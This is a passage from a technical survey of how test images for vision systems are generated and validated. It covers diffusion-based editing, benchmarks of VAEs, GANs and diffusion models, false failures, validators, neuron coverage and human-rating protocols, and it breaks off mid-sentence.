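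A filter needs the distance to every object to add haze or defocus realistically, and a single photograph does not record those distances. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* obtains them from stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side, and uses them to calculate the two effects. It tested several person detectors and reports cases in which performance dropped catastrophically after changes that people could barely see.

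Even correctly simulated fog can make a label wrong. At 200 metres, the formula leaves about 0.25% of the original light, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. A pedestrian at that distance is no longer visible in the image, so missing her is not a real detector failure.

### Editing on instruction

Since about 2023, testers have been able to edit images by describing the change in words. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* examined two ways to do this. In one, a vision-language model such as GPT-4V describes how a given photograph would look with, say, snow, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. In the other, called InstP2P, a specially trained diffusion model edits the photograph directly from the tester's instruction.

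The study sets three requirements for an edited test image. Alignment means that the requested change took place, faithfulness means that everything else stayed the same, and validity, in this study, means that the whole picture looks real. A system may pass a "snow" test that contains no snow if the edit is misaligned, and the image's original label may be wrong if the edit is unfaithful.

Twenty doctoral students with experience in testing vision systems scored the results from 0 to 5. Two students scored each of the ten kinds of edit, with 50 photographs per kind. The table gives the average scores for adding snow to street scenes. The last row is for an older image-translation network, of the general kind that *DeepRoad* used.

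| Editor | Alignment | Faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with a diffusion model | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| CogVLM with a diffusion model | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4V with a diffusion model | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| InstP2P | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Older translation network | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

InstP2P scored almost perfectly on two requirements because it usually returned the photograph unchanged. The older network added snow but kept almost nothing of the original photograph. The three vision-language models did better, although their faithfulness scores were only about 2 out of 5. The study counts scores above 2 as satisfactory, which is a low bar for a test that relies on the original photograph's label.

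According to the study, these editors work with broad features of an image, lose the fine details, and fill them in at random. When asked to close a person's eyes, they mostly painted in new ones. In a street scene, an editor could lose a lane marking or a distant pedestrian, then redraw the marking in another place or add a person who was never there. The faithfulness score doesn't separate such errors from harmless ones like a repainted shopfront. If an editor redraws each frame of a video separately, the random details also change from frame to frame, which produces the flicker that Baresi and colleagues trained a second network to reduce.

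The study also shows why testers need to check alignment separately. When the older network edited ordinary photographs instead of street scenes, it scored 0.1 for alignment, meaning the students saw almost no snow. Yet three image classifiers failed on 14.4% to 16.0% of its images, a higher rate than for any other edit in the comparison. A tester who trusted the label "snow" would have reported that the classifiers were weak in snow, although the images showed almost none.

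A different pair of students scored each kind of edit, so comparisons between editing models are more reliable than comparisons between kinds of edit, such as snow and closed eyes. The models are also old, and newer ones may preserve more detail.

### Three generative models on five tasks

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models under the same conditions. Earlier comparisons had varied the search method along with the generative model, which mixed the effects of the two. The benchmark also includes human judgement of the images. A later comparison, *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), scores tools by the errors they provoke and by how much they change the image, without human judgement.

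The benchmark, which appeared at a software-testing conference in 2025, covers handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and two classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, teddy bears and pizzas. For each task, every model produced 100 starting images. The search used only those that the classifier under test recognised correctly. It then altered the list of numbers $z$ behind each image:

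$$z_{new} = z + \epsilon\,\delta$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\delta$ is the size of the step. The search kept the 10 best of 25 variants, combined and altered them again, and stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. "Best" meant the smallest gap between the classifier's confidence in the right class and in its nearest rival. A further rule kept every number within the range that the model normally used.

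Two people from a pool of 364 then looked at each misclassified image and either chose its class or marked it as belonging to none. An image counted as valid only if both placed it in one of the task's classes. The table shows the results for the larger of two starting steps. The percentages in the last column are shares of the valid images.

| Task | Model | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid, with label kept |
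|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE | 99 | 73 (74%) | 36 (49%) |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 (70%) | 42 (63%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 (40%) | 12 (34%) |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 26 (39%) | 8 (31%) |
| | GAN | 83 | 30 (36%) | 15 (50%) |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 22 (23%) | 4 (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 (31%) | 4 (33%) |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 (32%) | 5 (23%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 (62%) | 37 (69%) |
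| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 (100%) | 9 (64%) |
| | GAN | 85 | 71 (84%) | 23 (32%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 82 (94%) | 46 (56%) |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 (80%) | 15 (75%) |
| | GAN | 99 | 86 (87%) | 44 (51%) |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 (100%) | 63 (86%) |

In total, only 363 of the 1,104 misclassified images were valid and kept their label. The other two thirds were not clear evidence that the classifier had made a mistake. Even the 363 may not be physically realistic, because they were checked for recognisability and nobody asked whether a camera could have taken them.

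Diffusion models did best on CIFAR-10 and produced the most usable images on both ImageNet tasks. The paper's text reports that they produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its results show 37 for diffusion models and 5 for GANs, or about seven times as many. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet mean little, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas to begin with.

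On digits, the diffusion model did worst. Maryam and colleagues had adapted Stable Diffusion, a general model trained on colour pictures, to tiny greyscale images. The search ran over the model's latent space of 16,384 numbers, although a handwritten digit has only 784 pixels. Diffusion is also slow. At 1.9 seconds per image, a full search of 250 rounds with 25 variants each takes more than three hours for a single teddy bear image, compared with about two minutes with the GAN.

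### How far to move from a real photograph

A small change keeps an image close to a real photograph but limits what the test can reveal. Adding faint noise to a picture of an empty road, for example, cannot test whether a system recognises an overturned lorry. Woodlief and colleagues rank simulation highest for variety of scenes and whole-image filters lowest, with their own method in between. They acknowledge that each of their checks excludes some possible scenes to make the rest more believable. Matching vanishing points more closely, for instance, would reduce perspective errors but leave fewer pairs of photographs to combine.

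Their results show that the safer edits turned up fewer inconsistencies. Repainting a car led to 53 in 50,000 images, while adding one led to 877, although both edits can change the same number of pixels. Adding a car also introduced errors of scale, overlap and shadow that repainting avoids.

Within one kind of generator, a larger step does not necessarily do more damage. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that their larger step, ten times the smaller one, harmed validity or labels. Across the three models for each task combined, the share of misclassified images that were valid and kept their label fell from 20% with the smaller step to 11% with the larger one for house numbers, and from 67% to 62% for pizzas. It stayed at 24% for CIFAR-10, and rose from 23% to 32% for handwritten digits and from 38% to 42% for teddy bears. The larger step also produced more usable images overall,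 363 compared with 271.

The two settings may differ less than they seem to, because the program doubled the step whenever a round brought no improvement. A search that began with small steps could therefore end with large ones, so the starting step is a poor guide to how far the final image had moved from the first. The benchmark did not report that distance.

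## Why unrealistic inputs produce false failures

An edited image can cause a false failure in four ways. The edit may change the correct answer while the tester keeps the old one, or it may leave the image with no correct answer. It may add a pattern that the system reacts to but no camera would record. Or the image may be physically possible but show conditions outside the operational design domain. An image can look real even if its correct answer has changed or its conditions are outside that domain, so checking whether it looks real won't catch every false failure.

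### When the expected answer is wrong or missing

Riccio and Tonella show a house number image that SINVAD made from a picture of a 5. Their assessors read it as a 1, but the tool counted an error because the classifier no longer answered "5". The snowy road has the same problem if the edit moves the edge of the road, because a system that finds the new edge exactly will be marked wrong under the old label.

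DeepXplore's brightness effect turned some digits almost completely white or black, so people could no longer recognise them. The classifier still has to output one of ten digits. If its output is random, it will differ from the original label nine times out of ten, and each mismatch counts as a failure.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trace these false failures to the structure of neural networks. A network has no separate check for unusable inputs, and a digit classifier usually has no output that means "not a digit", so it processes a blank image with many of the same neurons as a real one. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* attributes such failures to incorrect use of the system rather than a fault in it.

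Snow added to an image of a road can hide the lane so completely that nobody could say where it runs. Real blizzards do this too, so the image may show a physically possible scene, and it is a fair test of whether the car slows down or stops. It produces a false failure only if the tester requires the system to give the lane's position.

### When an artefact causes the error

Sometimes a vision system fails on a correctly labeled image that people can read easily, because the generator left an artifact in it. Suppose the generator adds snow with a faint, regular grid in it. The pedestrian is plainly visible, but the grid makes the detector miss her. Real snow has no such grid, so the miss is not evidence of how the detector will perform in winter.

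A tester could check this by making two more versions of the photograph, one with only the grid and one with only the snow. If the system misses the pedestrian in the first and finds her in the second, the grid is the likely cause.

Published studies mostly don't establish whether artefacts cause the failures that testers report, so how often this happens is largely unknown. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from reality. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely the images resemble real ones and how the car behaves. The reviewers caution that even those measurements don't establish that a particular difference changed a test's result.

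### When the scene is outside the operational design domain

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) examines tests that break the assumptions about how a system will operate. One of the systems tested is an aircraft autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. It failed whenever the throttle stayed almost closed and the controls held the nose well down for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, the pilot has to open the throttle far enough, and the plane cannot climb with its nose down, so these failures reveal no fault in the autopilot.

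The researchers found this condition by running some tests, predicting the results of others with statistical models that take less computation, and using a program to summarise the failures as if-then rules. The rules predicted whether a test would pass or fail with an average accuracy of 83%. But a real defect can also produce a rule, so someone has to compare each rule with the handbook or ask an expert.

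Suppose a manufacturer approves its lane-keeping system only for roads free of snow, and the system loses the lane in a realistic snow image. The failure shows what could happen if a driver used the system in snow anyway, but not that the system is defective on the roads it was built for. The car may therefore need a way to recognise snow and hand back control. Jodat and colleagues likewise say that such failures indicate a need for safeguards, for example against operator mistakes and faulty sensors, but that the tests do not exercise the system's main function.

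The tester can keep the image and change the expected answer from a lane position to a warning that the road is unsuitable. If the car is supposed to give that warning and doesn't, the failure is real.

Failures outside the domain can also help locate its limits. In a second case, a program that distributes network traffic failed when three of its high-priority classes together carried more than 75% of their maximum. An expert confirmed that these failures revealed no design fault, but engineers learned from them what load to stay below. Tests with increasing amounts of snow could likewise show where a lane-keeping system stops working, provided the images represent each amount correctly.

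### A few bad images can produce most of the failures

Suppose a generator makes 9,000 realistic images and 1,000 unrealistic ones, and the vision system fails on 2% of the realistic images and 40% of the unrealistic ones. That would give 180 real failures and 400 false ones, so 69% of the reported failures would be false even though 90% of the images are realistic.

In general, if $u$ is the share of unrealistic images, $f_u$ the system's failure rate on them and $f_r$ its failure rate on realistic images, the share of reported failures that are false is

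$$F = \frac{u f_u}{u f_u + (1-u) f_r}$$

The formula counts every failure on a realistic image as real, even if the label is wrong. It also counts every failure on an unrealistic image as false, although some may point to a weakness that real images would expose too.

Improving the system can make $F$ larger. If the system fails on only 0.2% of realistic images but still fails on 40% of unrealistic ones, 18 of the 418 reported failures are real and 96% are false. Riccio and Tonella report a similar pattern from one of their earlier experiments, in which people judged the images. Error-causing images were more likely to be invalid when the generator was testing a good system than when it was testing a poor one.

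Search usually raises $u$ as well. Many generators repeatedly select the variants that most reduce the system's confidence in the expected answer. Heavier snow over the pedestrian may reduce it, but so may smearing her into the snowbank, and the search does not distinguish between the two. If smearing reduces confidence more often, smeared images fill a growing share of each round. In the illustration, raising the unrealistic share from 10% to 30% raises the false share from 69% to 90%.

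The street scenes that Woodlief and colleagues edited fit this account. For most of the systems they tested, the judges rejected a larger share of the images that had lowered the system's score most. A short preliminary paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), made the related argument that the errors credited to early generators' thorough exploration of the network more likely came from a search aimed at fooling it.

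### What a validator removes

A validator can discard many of the bad images before anyone inspects the failures. Suppose it rejects 80% of the unrealistic images and wrongly rejects 10% of the realistic ones. If those rates are the same for images on which the system fails, 80 false failures and 162 real ones remain. The false share falls to 33%, and 18 real failures are lost. With $a$ for the share of unrealistic images that the validator wrongly accepts and $b$ for the share of realistic ones that it wrongly rejects, the formula becomes

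$$F = \frac{u f_u a}{u f_u a + (1-u) f_r (1-b)}$$

The result is much worse if the validator and the system err on the same images. Suppose the validator's overall rates stay the same, but among the images on which the system fails, the validator wrongly accepts 40% of the unrealistic ones and wrongly rejects half of the realistic ones. It then makes correspondingly fewer mistakes on the images that the system handles correctly.

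| Illustration | Real failures reported | False failures reported | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 180 | 400 | 69% |
| Validator errs independently of the system | 162 | 80 | 33% |
| Validator errs on the same images | 90 | 160 | 64% |

The validator in the last row barely reduces the false share and discards half of the real failures. Testing its accuracy on a random set of images would not reveal this, because its overall error rates are the same in both rows. The values of $a$ and $b$ that matter are those for images where the system fails.

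The validator and the vision system are likely to share errors because developers often train both on the same pictures. If a realistic scene is unlike any of those pictures, the system may misread it and the validator may reject it. Conversely, a distortion that misleads one network may also mislead another that has learned similar features.

In an extreme case, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) used SINVAD to make 100 driving images that caused a steering model to err (*Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*). The images were so blurred that human assessors rejected every one, yet three of the four validators in the study each accepted at least 99.

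Using the same validator to guide the search and check its results can also lead to shared errors. Dola and colleagues changed DeepXplore's search to favor images that both caused an error and scored well with a variational autoencoder trained on real digits. The search found 5.6 times as many valid digits as before, but validity was judged with the same autoencoder. This kind of search can also find images that the autoencoder wrongly accepts.

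Zhang, Keung and colleagues checked a similar method with human assessors. They combined DeepXplore's brightness changes with a validator that accepts an image if its features lie close enough to those of the training images. The assessors accepted 85% of the resulting driving images, compared with 75% when the search ignored the validator. However, the validator had accepted all of the images in the first group, including the 15% that the assessors rejected.

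### How invalid images distort coverage

Software testers use coverage to judge how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program, for instance by counting the lines of code that the tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate above a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and argued that it showed how thorough a test was better than code coverage did.

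In one study, all 10,000 real digits in the MNIST test set together activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. A generator rewarded for activating the rest may do so most easily with images that don't look like digits.

Dola and colleagues tested how invalid images affect coverage, again using an autoencoder to decide which images were invalid. In one digit network with 52 neurons, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 neurons and 100 invalid ones activated 35. The two sets together activated 42, so adding the invalid images raised coverage from 69% to 81%. Part of that rise may come from doubling the number of images.

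They repeated the comparison with eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures. Invalid images matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones in 72% of cases. However, a third of the cases had no valid images, because the autoencoder rejected every image from one generator. In the remaining 64 cases, by their published figures, the invalid images did at least as well 38 times, or 59%. That still undermines coverage as a sign of a good test set, since a tester could often raise it by adding useless images.

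In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined how seeking higher neuron coverage affects test images. They added a reward for activating more neurons to two standard methods of altering images to fool a network, and produced 2,095 sets of 100 images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, only one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. Coverage was not a good guide to finding errors either, with two strongly positive correlations and 33 negative ones.

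However, the researchers used statistical scores, not human judgments, to measure how natural the images looked, and they counted an error when an altered image fooled the network. They point out that they found correlations, which don't prove that coverage itself causes the harm.

Later researchers have tried to improve coverage measures instead of abandoning them. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) discards invalid images first, then measures the variety of the rest. The method divides the range of each coordinate in a generative model's latent space into intervals, then counts how many combinations of intervals the test images reach for each set of three coordinates. With 20 intervals per coordinate, any three coordinates allow up to 8,000 combinations.

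A blank image can no longer raise the score if the filter removes it, but the score now depends on how good the filter is. The debate is not settled, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review another measure that accounts for the data distribution in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

### What a strict filter throws away

However, filtering may also remove the rare cases that testing is supposed to find. A validator trained on images from sunny drives may reject a real photograph of snow because its training data included nothing similar. It could also have rejected an image of the white truck against a bright sky.

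Some validators reject many usable images. Riccio and Tonella tested one autoencoder-based validator on digits to which DLFuzz had added faint noise, and it rejected 59 of the 99 images that people considered valid. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, and slight noise there was enough to make an image look different from them. In the study by Zhang, Keung and colleagues, the same validator rejected 94 of 96 valid digits with a small patch over them.

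These figures don't show how many real failures a filter would lose. People could read the digits, but a camera would rarely produce the noise, and perhaps rarely the patches, so a tester concerned with failures in the field may lose little by discarding these images. The figures also depend on the validator. Another one that Riccio and Tonella tried accepted all 99 of the noisy digits.

The harm from filtering also depends on which real failures it removes. In the illustration with independent errors, the validator removes 338 reports that people would otherwise have to inspect, of which 320 are false and 18 are real failures. If the 18 have the same causes as the 162 that remain, the tester will probably still find every defect. But if they are the only images that show snow at night, the tester will learn nothing about that condition.

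A tester can limit the damage by keeping rejected failures and inspecting a sample of them. In the illustration, a random sample of 60 would contain about three real failures. If all three showed snow at night, the tester would have good reason to look at the other rejected images of snow at night.

Another approach is to make rare but valid images on purpose. Dola does this with a generative model in which common images lie near the centre of the latent space and unusual ones lie further out. It can draw images from an outer shell, for example outside the central 97% of the distribution but inside the central 99%. With two latent dimensions, that shell would be a ring between about 2.65 and 3.03 standard deviations from the centre.

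"Rare" here means rare in the training data. If that data contains only sunny drives, the shell may contain unusual sunny roads but is unlikely to contain a snowy one. To keep scenes like the snowy road, a filter has to reject images for being physically impossible rather than unfamiliar.

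## Asking people whether a test image is realistic

Researchers often ask people to judge test images because most people can recognise a pedestrian in a kind of weather they have never seen photographed, while a validator trained on sunny drives may not. Researchers also use these judgements to evaluate validators. People's answers depend on the question, and researchers who report "realism" have often asked quite different questions.

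### What each question measures

The simplest method is to ask people what the picture shows, which tests both validity and label preservation. Maryam and colleagues did this, as did Riccio and Tonella in a study with 220 assessors. Other researchers ask something like "Is there a pizza in this picture?", which makes a yes more likely because someone who would have called a smeared disc a plate may accept it as a pizza once the question suggests the word. A cartoon pizza would pass with either question, since neither is about realism.

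Raters can score an image's realism on a scale, typically from 1 to 5, but they have to decide for themselves what "realism" means. One rater may mark down a blurry picture, while another may mark down a sharp picture of something unlikely.

Researchers can also mix generated images with real photographs and ask people to tell them apart. Every answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can check how good the raters are. But this measures whether people can find any sign of editing. A garbled shop sign will reveal that an image is generated even if it has no effect on a lane-keeping system.

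Showing people the original next to the altered image is the best way to catch unintended changes. With the snowy road, people might name the pedestrian correctly and find the snow convincing, but notice that a lane marking had moved only when they compare the two images. But people who see both images know which one was altered and may object to differences that don't matter.

### Checking the raters

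*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full protocol for asking people whether photographs have been altered. It was written for attacks that fool image classifiers with large changes, such as recolouring a wall. The attacks' inventors often claim that people won't notice these changes.

Volunteers first look at five colour-vision plates, and one mistake excludes them. They then see six pairs of images and must pick the altered one in at least five, which someone guessing would do about 11% of the time. In the main task, each rater sees 50 genuine photographs and 50 altered ones, and scores each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six extra images test attention. Three are so heavily corrupted that no attentive rater would call them real, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers exclude anyone who fails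 two of the six.

The first experiment recruited 128 people through a service that had already screened out those who reported colour blindness or poor English, but only 74 finished without failing a check. Seventeen failed the colour test and sixteen failed the image pairs. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of those who failed the colour test were inattentive rather than colour-blind. Screening with the image pairs keeps people who are good at spotting edits, so the final scores could overstate how easily everyone else would spot them.

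### Why a study needs genuine photographs

The protocol's most useful feature is the 50 genuine photographs. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, each with its own group of raters:

| Attack | Mean score, altered images | Mean score, genuine images | Gap | Attempts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
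| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |

People gave genuine photographs only about half of the available positive score, and rated them lower when the altered images were more convincing. When the altered images were made with AdvPP, which subtly sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds, the genuine photographs scored 0.59. A realism score for generated images therefore means little unless the same people have rated real photographs in the same session.

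The protocol counts an attack as unnoticeable only if it passes an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the two averages are close. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough, because a study with too few raters could miss a real difference. If $\Delta$ is the genuine average minus the altered average, the researchers must reject both the hypothesis that $\Delta$ is below −0.2 and the hypothesis that it is above +0.2. They chose 0.2 because the average for genuine photographs varied by roughly that much between random groups of raters. All six attacks failed the test, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the limit.

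NCF, the attack that fooled the classifier most often, was also the one people found least convincing. A tester who ranked generators by how many failures they cause would have put NCF first.

### How many raters, and how many images

Fazlija and colleagues chose 50 raters after drawing 50 million random groups of that size from their first three experiments and finding that the averages hardly varied. A study of this kind costs about £215.

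Fifty raters are enough to judge a generator overall, but not to judge each of its images. NCF produced about 2,700 altered images, which received 3,050 ratings, an average of just over one per image. A tester who needs to know whether a single failure is false has to show the image that caused it to several people.

Results from many raters and few images, by contrast, are hard to generalize. If 20 people rate the same four pictures, the study will measure very precisely what they think of those four, but it will provide little evidence about the next thousand.

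### Measuring agreement

When several people judge the same images, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more the raters agree than they would by chance. Suppose $n$ people judge each image, and $n_{ij}$ of them give image $i$ the answer $j$. The share of pairs of raters who agree on that image is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Write $\bar P$ for the average of $P_i$ over all images, and $p_j$ for the share of all answers that were $j$. Two answers drawn at random would match with probability $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, and kappa is

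$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

Suppose three people judge whether four road images are realistic. All three accept image A, two accept B, one accepts C and nobody accepts D. Every pair of raters agrees on A and D, but only one of the three pairs agrees on each of B and C, so the average agreement is $\bar P = (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 0.67$. Half of the twelve answers were "realistic", so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $\kappa = (0.67 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.33$. By a common convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 count as "fair" agreement, which here means that the raters split on half of the images.

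Kappa can also be low when people agree about nearly everything. If all three people accept images A, B and C, and two of the three accept D, then 83% of pairs agree. But eleven of the twelve answers are "realistic", so chance alone would produce 85% agreement, and kappa is −0.09. This matters for good generators, because most of their images will fall into one category. A study should also report the plain percentage of agreement.

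### What to do with disputed images

Some researchers drop an image after a single objection, as Woodlief and colleagues did with three judges. Others follow the majority. Suppose each of three judges independently accepts a good image 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If one objection is enough to drop an image, 73% of good images and 3% of bad ones are kept. Under majority voting, 97% of good images and 22% of bad ones are kept. The stricter rule suits a tester who wants to report only failures they are confident are real, but it discards more than a quarter of the good images.

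Both calculations assume that judges err independently. If judges disagree about an image because it is hard to read, a fourth judge won't resolve the disagreement, and it makes more sense to keep such images as a separate group. Human drivers would presumably find those scenes hard too, and a tester may want to know what the car does in them.

### HyNeA's images of sharks, hens and pizzas

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, used a small human study to evaluate a generator called HyNeA. HyNeA starts with an image from a diffusion model that the classifier recognises correctly. It then adjusts an auxiliary network that steers the diffusion model, moving the classifier step by step towards a chosen wrong answer while keeping the pixels close to the starting image. HyNeA needs access to the classifier's internal calculations,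 but it tries only about 25 images per failure, compared with about 2,500 for a rival generator, Mimicry.

Each rater saw 22 generated images and one attention check. For each image, they scored realism from 1 to 5 and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the original object was present. The images came in two batches, which received 11 and 9 usable responses.

| Generator | Images in the study | Original object still present | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" |
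|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |

GIFTbench is the search method that Maryam and colleagues built for their benchmark, used here with a diffusion model. It supports only two of the ten classes, so its scores come from four pictures, and one picture could change its label score by up to 25 percentage points. The comparison with Mimicry is based on more evidence.

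Every HyNeA image of these classes fooled the classifier, but people confirmed the original object only 79% of the time. Roughly a fifth of the apparent failures are therefore doubtful, compared with about 70% for Mimicry. The realism score of 0.750 corresponds to a rating of 4 if the researchers rescaled the 1–5 ratings to 0–1. It is harder to interpret because the raters saw no real photographs, so we don't know how they would have rated a real hen.

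Kappa was 0.336, almost the same as in the worked example with four road images. The low rate of "unsure" answers is consistent with this low kappa, because it reflects only the doubts of individual raters. If half of them firmly say "yes" to an image and the other half firmly say "no", they disagree without giving any "unsure" answers.

Weissl and colleagues also checked whether a computed score could replace some of this work. As they varied HyNeA's settings, human realism ratings closely followed FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images (rank correlation 0.82). Fazlija and colleagues found almost the reverse across their six attacks, where a combination of seven computed scores put NCF first and AdvPP near the bottom. Sample size may explain part of this, since AdvPP supplied only about 240 images and distances like FID tend to be larger for small sets.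 Still, a score that tracks human ratings within one generator may not track them across different generators.

### Unrealistic, or just unusual?

*AutoMT* describes a tool that uses language models to turn traffic rules into driving tests. For example, it turns the rule about stopping at a red light into a test that adds a red light to a recorded scene and checks whether the car slows down. The tool edits an image and then generates a short video from it. Fifteen licensed drivers compared 118 of these videos with the originals and rated how realistic they were. The mean was 3.61 out of 5, the median was 4, and 64.5% of the videos scored above neutral.

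The ratings cover only what was left after an automatic filter removed more than half of the tool's output. Drivers also had to consider both visual quality and consistency with the original in one answer, although the two are separate. Agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27 even when weighted to treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5.

Drivers had to explain their low ratings, and three of the explanations describe different problems that a rating alone can't distinguish. In one video, the editor had removed some trees to make room for a group of pedestrians. The trees didn't matter to the test, but an editor that removes trees could also remove a road sign. Another video, with an added yellow light, looked blurred and unnaturally smooth, which could itself disrupt a driving system. In the third, a driver objected that pedestrians rarely appear on that kind of road. Since they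 can appear there, discarding the video for its low score could mean missing a real failure.

The same drivers also judged whether the system's speed and steering were reasonable. They agreed with the tool's rules on 66.2% of the tests. The rules reported a violation in 44.1% of the tests, and the drivers saw nothing wrong in a third of those. In one such case, the tool had added snow and the system kept its speed. The drivers considered this safe, although *AutoMT* treats slowing down as correct in principle. The drivers' judgments were not very reliable either, since they agreed only weakly with one another on this question (a kappa of 0.25).

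### Judging a simulated drive

Opinions also depend on who is watching and how. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, showed 50 people drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. The participants watched on a screen, then in a virtual-reality headset from outside the car and from the driver's seat. After each simulator, they rated its realism and explained the rating.

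Participants aged 18 to 30 rated realism 17% higher than older participants, while gender made no difference. Most participants had a background in academic computer science, so the size of the age effect may not carry over to other groups. Still, because of this effect, two studies could score the same simulator differently if only one recruited students.

The explanations mostly concerned the look of the scenery, cars and other objects, with 32 favourable comments and 14 critical ones. The number, size and placement of things in traffic drew more criticism than praise (14 comments to 11). On the feeling of being there, 16 comments were favourable and 2 were critical, and several people mentioned the driver's seat. A headset can make a scene more convincing in this way without making the images more like a camera's.

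Participants rated CARLA drives as significantly safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard ($p = 0.013$). The study doesn't show that this control made the simulation seem more realistic. But when people serve as the test oracle, the same driving system may get a better verdict because they could control the car's speed.

### Requiring the system to tolerate what people tolerate

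In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measure how much an image can be changed before people stop recognising what it shows, and require the vision system to tolerate as much change. They don't ask people whether the changed image is realistic.

To compare changes as different as frost and blur, they need one measure of how strongly an image has changed. They start from VIF, a score that estimates how much visible information survives. It is 1 if the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. The visual change is

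$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

except that it is set to 0 if people couldn't see the change or if the change improved the image. VIF suits changes such as blur, noise and altered brightness, which weaken or disturb the picture locally. It isn't designed for edits that add a pedestrian.

About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each image showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. That point was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur, so people could still recognize cars when almost all of the measured information was gone.

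Under the first requirement, the system must be as accurate on altered images as on the originals, up to this limit. This standard is relative, so a model that recognises one car in three both before and after the change meets it. Under the second requirement, which can be checked without labels, the system's answers must stay as stable under larger changes as under barely visible ones.

The published check is stricter than the requirement. A model passes only if its estimated accuracy loss plus 1.645 standard errors is zero or less. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points under noise that people tolerate, with a standard error of 0.61, so its total is 1.45 points and it fails. Even a model that truly lost nothing would pass only about 5% of the time, because it would have to score higher on the altered images than on the originals by chance. Allowing a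 small margin, like the 0.2 in the Scooter protocol, would fix this.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested the whole visible range of each corruption and found that the gap between networks and people is larger than earlier measurements had shown, especially on blurred images.

There is a good case for using human performance as the minimum standard. The system is taking over a person's job, so if anyone glancing at the picture can see the car, the state of the picture is a poor excuse for missing it. Human performance is much less convincing as a maximum, because then nothing a person misses in a fifth of a second would count as a failure of the system. A car that has radar, or a camera that works better than the eye at night, should do better than that.

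The limit also depends on the task. People may recognise a car through heavy blur but be unable to tell whether it is 30 or 40 metres away, a difference that matters for a braking system. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their data apply only to the task, type of image and kind of change they tested.

People can make out what a picture shows even with far more noise than a working camera would add, so their tolerance of an image does not establish that it is physically realisable.

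### Where people are poor judges

People find small images hard to read. Hu and colleagues ran their experiment on ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels. These are the largest visual changes that left human accuracy intact:

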